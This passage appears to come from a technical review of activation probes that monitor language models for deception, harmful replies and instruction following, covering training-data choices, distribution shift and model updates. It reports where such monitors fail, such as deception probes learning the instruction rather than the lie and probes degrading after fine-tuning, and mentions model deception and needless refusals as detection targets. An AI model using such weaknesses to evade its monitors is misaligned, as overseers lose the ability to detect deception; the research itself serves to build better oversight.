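Many deception probes learn from pairs in which the model's words are the same and only the instruction differs, so the probe learns whatever distinguishes the two instructions. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, factual statements, layer and token selection. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and none of the other choices explained more than 2.7%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

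These shares depend on how widely each choice varied. The instructions covered behaviours as different as bluffing, forgery and white lies, while all the training texts were factual statements.

Picking a good pair in advance is difficult:

| Instruction pair | How the researchers chose it | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Taken from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.689 |
| Best single pair | 150 labelled examples from three of the ten test datasets | 0.721 |
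| Best pair for each dataset | Results on that dataset | 0.797 |

Nobody could use the last method on unlabelled data, and picking the best of many probes by their test scores inflates the result. Luck alone doesn't explain the pattern, though, because when the researchers picked the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated datasets for 16 known types of deception, and the probe trained for the matching type beat the default in 12 cases. A company that knows which type of deception it fears could therefore benefit from training a probe for it, but the matching probes' average of 0.797 is still far below the oracles.

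A probe trained this way may detect the instruction instead of the lie. Jayabahu trained probes to detect a deceptive instruction in four wordings and tested them on a fifth. AUROC ranged from 0.404 to 1.000, depending on the wording and the layer, so some probes hadn't even learned to detect the instruction across wordings.

Probes may transfer better when they are trained on lies that the model tells without being instructed to. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on spontaneous deception were almost perfectly accurate on instructed deception. But probes trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty did no better than chance on spontaneous ones. However, spontaneous lies are much harder to collect and label than instructed ones.

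A text classifier can't learn much from pairs with identical answers, because the pairs differ only in the wording of the instruction. For an LLM judge, the equivalent step is to describe the relevant kind of deception in the prompt. This could help a lot, since the prompt strongly affected how many injections Fomin's judge caught. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* doesn't compare its targeted probes with a judge given the same descriptions.

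### Covering every kind of case

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) asked how many synthetic examples a probe needs and what they should contain. Each probe reads layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT and detects either high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that follow the user's instruction. The test data contain 6,462 conversations of 14 kinds. The kinds for instruction following include conversations with needless refusals and conversations where the answer ignores a newly supplied document.

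Four language models wrote the training conversations. A general prompt contained only the definition of the concept and one example, while a detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test data. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations. The table shows ranges across the four language models.

| | High-stakes | Harmful replies | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
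| Kinds of conversation | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| AUROC, 590 examples, general prompt | 0.84–0.90 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.67–0.79 |
| AUROC, 590 examples, detailed prompt | 0.93–0.95 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.71–0.93 |
| AUROC, oracle | 0.98 | At least 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Median examples for half the gain | 22 | 22 | 164 |
| AUROC, trained on one kind and tested on others | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Describing the missing kinds of examples in the prompt helped most where the general prompt had done worst. Adding more examples from the general prompt did not always help. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote the examples, the instruction probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 with 80 general examples to 0.71 with 590.

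Instruction-following probes need more data because examples of one kind can't replace examples of another. When Checkervarty trained and tested on a single kind, all three concepts needed only 7 to 11 examples to reach half of the gain. But training an instruction-following probe on needless refusals does little to help it recognize ignored documents, while for high-stakes probes, examples of one kind are nearly enough for the others.

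A developer can estimate this before seeing any real traffic. Let K be the number of kinds and T the average AUROC when a probe trained on one kind is tested on the others. The number of examples needed for a single kind is then multiplied by roughly

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If one kind covers all the others, T and R are both 1. If the kinds have nothing in common, T is 0.5 and R equals K. On real examples of instruction following, T was 0.59, so the formula gives R = 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1. The measured value was 4.7. The formula was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 kinds in the real data.

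The scores are probably somewhat optimistic for a company with no data from its own users. Checkervarty used labelled development data from the same sources as the test data to decide when to stop training, even for the general prompt. The detailed prompts also relied on knowing how the test data were built.

This remedy isn't specific to activations. A fine-tuned text classifier could learn from the same conversations, and it might do very well on the kinds where every negative reply is a templated refusal. Checkervarty's main experiments don't include such a classifier, and the evidence from other studies is indirect. Hopkins and colleagues found that more varied data didn't help text detectors, but they didn't try it on probes. Adding target examples helped in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, which tried this only on probes.

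### Do more flexible probes help?

No linear probe could separate the dangerous topics from the harmless ones in the earlier four-topic example. The formula x² − y², where x and y are the two numbers in each activation, separates them because it equals +1 for weapons and poisons and −1 for cooking and sport.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built probes that add such terms to the linear score:

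score = b + w·h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·h)ᵏ

Here k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64, and the probe learns each direction uₖᵣ and weight λₖᵣ. The researchers trained probes on about 69,000 prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests, using layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B-IT. They then applied the probes to three other datasets without changing the threshold. The table gives percentages.

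| Probe | ToxicChat, caught | ToxicChat, FPR | OpenAI Moderation, caught | OpenAI Moderation, FPR | HarmBench, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 78.7 | 12.5 | 85.4 | 32.6 | 99.0 |
| Small neural network | 82.8 | 10.1 | 89.7 | 34.5 | 99.5 |
| Polynomial | 82.2 | 8.0 | 90.0 | 32.0 | 100.0 |

On ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, the polynomial probe caught more harmful texts than the linear probe and raised fewer false alarms. Changing the linear probe's threshold couldn't have achieved both improvements, so the polynomial probe's extra capacity helped under shift.

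Many of the remaining false alarms come from different definitions of harm. For example, the probes flagged a request for bikini wallpapers, which ToxicChat labels harmless. No choice of probe direction can fix this mismatch without information about the new definition. A developer can write that definition into a judge's prompt but has to give a probe new examples.

Extra capacity may be useless or harmful with small training sets, which Oldfield and colleagues didn't test. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained truth probes on textbook-style medical statements and tested them on other styles of writing. A small neural network gained only 0.037 AUROC on average, and in 15 of 16 cases the gain was within the margin of error. On the style least like a textbook, the plain difference of means beat logistic regression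 by 0.070. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, a flexible classifier did better than a simple one on familiar benchmarks but worse on new ones.

Oldfield and colleagues compared their probes with LLM judges only on WildGuardMix, which gave the probes an advantage because they were trained on data from it. The linear probe and GPT-4o mini had nearly the same F1 score (which combines precision and the share of harmful prompts caught), at 86.9 and 86.6. The polynomial probe scored 88.5. We don't know how the judges would have done on the other three datasets.

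*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) gives a text baseline the same extra capacity as the probe, although it doesn't test distribution shift. It looks for spatial relations, such as one object being left of another, in the text-processing part of CLIP, a model that links images and text. By the study's own measure, a small neural network scored up to 0.214 on early-layer activations and 0.218 on word counts. Logistic regression on word counts scored 0.359, better than either.

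### When the model changes instead of the data

Updating a chatbot changes its activations, even if users keep sending the same requests. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, updated the models in twelve ways, and tested the unchanged probes on the same examples. Some updates used quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, and others used LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of additional weights.

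| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Losses varied by task. Probes for personal data lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe. AUROC could also understate the loss. For high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by 0.014 across all updates, but the share of positives caught at an FPR of 1% fell by about 12 percentage points.

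In the oracle test, probes retrained on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, which again suggests that the old probes' direction was wrong. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts, fits a matrix A so that A·h_new is close to h_old, and gives the old probe A·h_new instead of h_new. In a separate set of 216 tests, 111 probes needed repair, and all met Duan's criterion for success, which required recovering only half of the loss or getting back above 0.70. The results were often much better. For personal data, the repaired probes scored 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

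Larger updates to a model don't always damage a probe more. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested safety probes in four model families. The probes kept similar accuracy when the researchers moved them from a base model to its instruction-tuned version, or to a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The angle between the old and new models' safety directions poorly predicted whether a probe still worked. The probes clearly beat a text-only baseline on XSTest, the source of their training prompts, but their advantage was much smaller on OR-Bench, an independent dataset.

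Text classifiers have a clear advantage when only the chatbot changes. If the label concerns the user's request, a separate text classifier receives the same text and gives exactly the same score. If the label concerns the chatbot's answers, an update can change their wording and mislead a text classifier too. Duan notes that text-based monitors are easier to reuse across models but doesn't measure how accurate they remain after such an update.
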